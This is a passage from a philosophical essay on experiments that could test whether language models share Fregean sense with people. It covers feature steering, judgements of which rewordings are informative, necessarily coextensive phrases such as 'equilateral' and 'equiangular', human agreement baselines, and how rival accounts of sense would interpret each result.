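The experimenters can separate these explanations by telling the model that, on the dorrin's planet, having a heart doesn't predict whether an animal has kidneys. If steering still raises the answers about circulation but no longer raises those about waste, the model was probably relying on the inference from hearts to kidneys. If steering still raises both, the feature is more likely to represent something broader. People could answer the same questions after reading that the dorrin has a heart, and comparing their answers with the steered model's would show how closely its inferences match those that people draw from the words.

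The experimenters have to decide before they start which answers would support which label. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss why loose standards are a problem. On many accounts, what a state represents depends on its causes and effects within some computation. If researchers can match a network's parts to a computation however they like, they can find evidence for too many computations, and so for too many contents. If teams could choose their questions after seeing the results, one could probably find a set that favoured hearts and another a set that favoured kidneys.

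### Which rewordings are informative?

Frege introduced sense to explain why some true identities are informative, so researchers could also test whether people and models judge the same identities to be informative. They would need pairs of phrases that apply to the same things. Some pairs would be trivial, such as "has a heart" and "possesses a heart", and others would be informative, such as "has a heart" and "has a kidney". People and the model would judge whether someone who understands both phrases in a pair could learn something from being told that they apply to the same things.

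In a separate task, the model and people both decide whether each phrase applies to a particular animal or object. Suppose the model agrees with the majority of people on 192 of 200 classifications, but on only 22 of 40 judgements about whether a pair of phrases is informative. Half the pairs are informative, and guessing would produce agreement on about 20.

| Task | Agreement with people | Percentage | Chance |
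|---|---|---|---|
| Does the phrase apply to this thing? | 192 of 200 | 96% | 50% |
| Is the rewording informative? | 22 of 40 | 55% | 50% |

This pattern would suggest shared reference without shared sense. The model would apply the phrases to the same things people do, but would not recognise which phrases present those things differently. Forty pairs are too few to be confident in that conclusion. Someone guessing would get at least 22 right about a third of the time, and a model that actually agreed with people on nearly 70% of such pairs could plausibly score this low. The researchers should also ask the model each question several times. If its answers are stable but differ from people's, it may be drawing distinctions of its own. If they change at random, it may not understand the task.

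A high score would have a different weakness, because a model might know from its training text which sentences people find surprising, much as the models in the sensorimotor study could report how strongly people smell or touch things. So the experimenters should also measure whether a rewording is informative for the model itself. They can describe invented animals with one phrase, have the model answer a list of questions, and then tell it that a second phrase applies to exactly the same animals. An informative rewording should let the model answer questions it could not answer before, while "possesses a heart" should not help a model that has already read "has a heart".

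The pairs should be new, or at least uncommon. Philosophers have used "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" since Quine, so a model's training data may include many explanations of why they differ in meaning. The data will also contain "heart" far more often than "kidney", and the model may label any pair with a rare word informative. Each informative pair should therefore be matched with a trivial pair whose words are equally common and look equally different from each other.

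### Pairs that could not come apart

A model might separate hearts from kidneys by considering animals that don't exist. That won't work for equilateral and equiangular triangles, because in ordinary plane geometry every possible triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, and vice versa. But a pupil can understand both phrases and still need a proof that they pick out the same triangles.

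The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between contents that are equivalent in every possible situation. Its examples include "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". If sense also distinguishes between such contents, a test of shared sense must include pairs like these.

The steering experiment could also use geometry. Suppose a feature is active for every equilateral triangle. Researchers could add it while the model reads about a four-sided shape, then ask the model what the shape looks like. If the feature represents the triangles as having equal sides, the model should tend to describe a rhombus, whose angles can differ. If it represents them as having equal angles, the model should tend to describe a rectangle, whose sides can differ. The answer "square" would fit both possibilities.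 The test works only if the feature has a similar effect on shapes other than triangles, so the researchers would have to check that first.

### How much do people agree?

To interpret a model's score, researchers need to know how well people do on the same test. They could measure how often each person agrees with the majority of the others on the same 40 pairs. If people typically agree on 36, a model that agrees on 22 falls well outside the human range. If people agree on only 24, the test hardly distinguishes the model from another speaker, and it can't measure a shared sense because most individual speakers would fail it too.

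Some disagreement will come from differences in what people know. A zoologist may think the fact that animals with hearts have kidneys is too obvious to count as news, even though a beginner could learn it. Researchers should therefore include both experts and beginners, and ask them what someone who only understood the words could doubt. They should ask the model the same question, because it was trained on a great deal of zoology.

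Total scores can also hide differences in which questions people and models get wrong. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests borrowing methods developed for studying infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. It argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. A model could match the average human score while labeling "possesses a heart" informative and "has a kidney" trivial, mistakes that few competent speakers would make together. So researchers should compare the answers pair by pair.

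### How each result bears on the accounts of sense

Philosophers who disagree about what makes senses the same would read these results differently.

| Result | Who would take it to support a claim about sense | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| The model transfers facts between "Ostrel" and "Denmoor" but refuses to swap them in Mara's beliefs | Someone who relies on the criterion of difference or on mental files would conclude that the model has two presentations | A Millian would deny that the names differ in meaning |
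| Steering the heart feature changes inferences about circulation but not about waste | A conceptual role theorist would count this towards shared sense | Someone who thinks sense includes perception would want more than inferences |
| The model agrees with people about every imagined animal but can't tell which rewordings about triangles are informative | Someone who identifies senses with intensions would say that they match | Someone who identifies them with procedures or roles would say that they don't |
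| The model agrees with people on 192 of 200 classifications but 22 of 40 judgements of informativeness | Someone who relies on the criterion of difference or on roles would suspect shared reference without shared sense | Someone who identifies senses with intensions would first ask about imagined cases |

The last two results show why experimenters should state their standard for shared sense before they report that a model meets it, since more data would not decide between the standards.

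Speaks's objection to the criterion of difference also applies to the test of informativeness. The researchers compare a person's judgement about a pair of sentences with the model's, which assumes that both understand the sentences in the same way. If the model understood "kidney" as people understand "liver", both might still find the pair informative, for different reasons. Agreement across many pairs, together with the right inferences after steering, would make such a mix-up less likely, but it would not provide the independent test of sameness that Speaks found missing.

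No experimental result could determine which inferences belong to the sense of a word. Someone who learns that mammal hearts have four chambers may have learned a fact about hearts or improved their grasp of the word "heart". Experimenters can choose a list of inferences and report how well the model matches it, but they have to choose the list on philosophical grounds.

The experiments also cannot settle questions about history and environment. Like probes and patching, they could not distinguish a trained model from an accidental duplicate of it. Chalmers suggests that researchers can deal with externalism either by including facts about a system's environment when they interpret it, or by studying only what he calls narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. For "water", a researcher using narrow content might write "the clear liquid around here". Speakers on Earth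 and Twin Earth would share that presentation but not its reference.

Feelings raise the hardest version of this problem. Researchers could steer a feature labelled "fear" and find that the model draws every inference people draw from the word, including those that separate fear from danger and from anxiety. The model could also match human judgements about which descriptions of fear are informative. These results would not show that the model had the kind of concept of fear that Loar describes.
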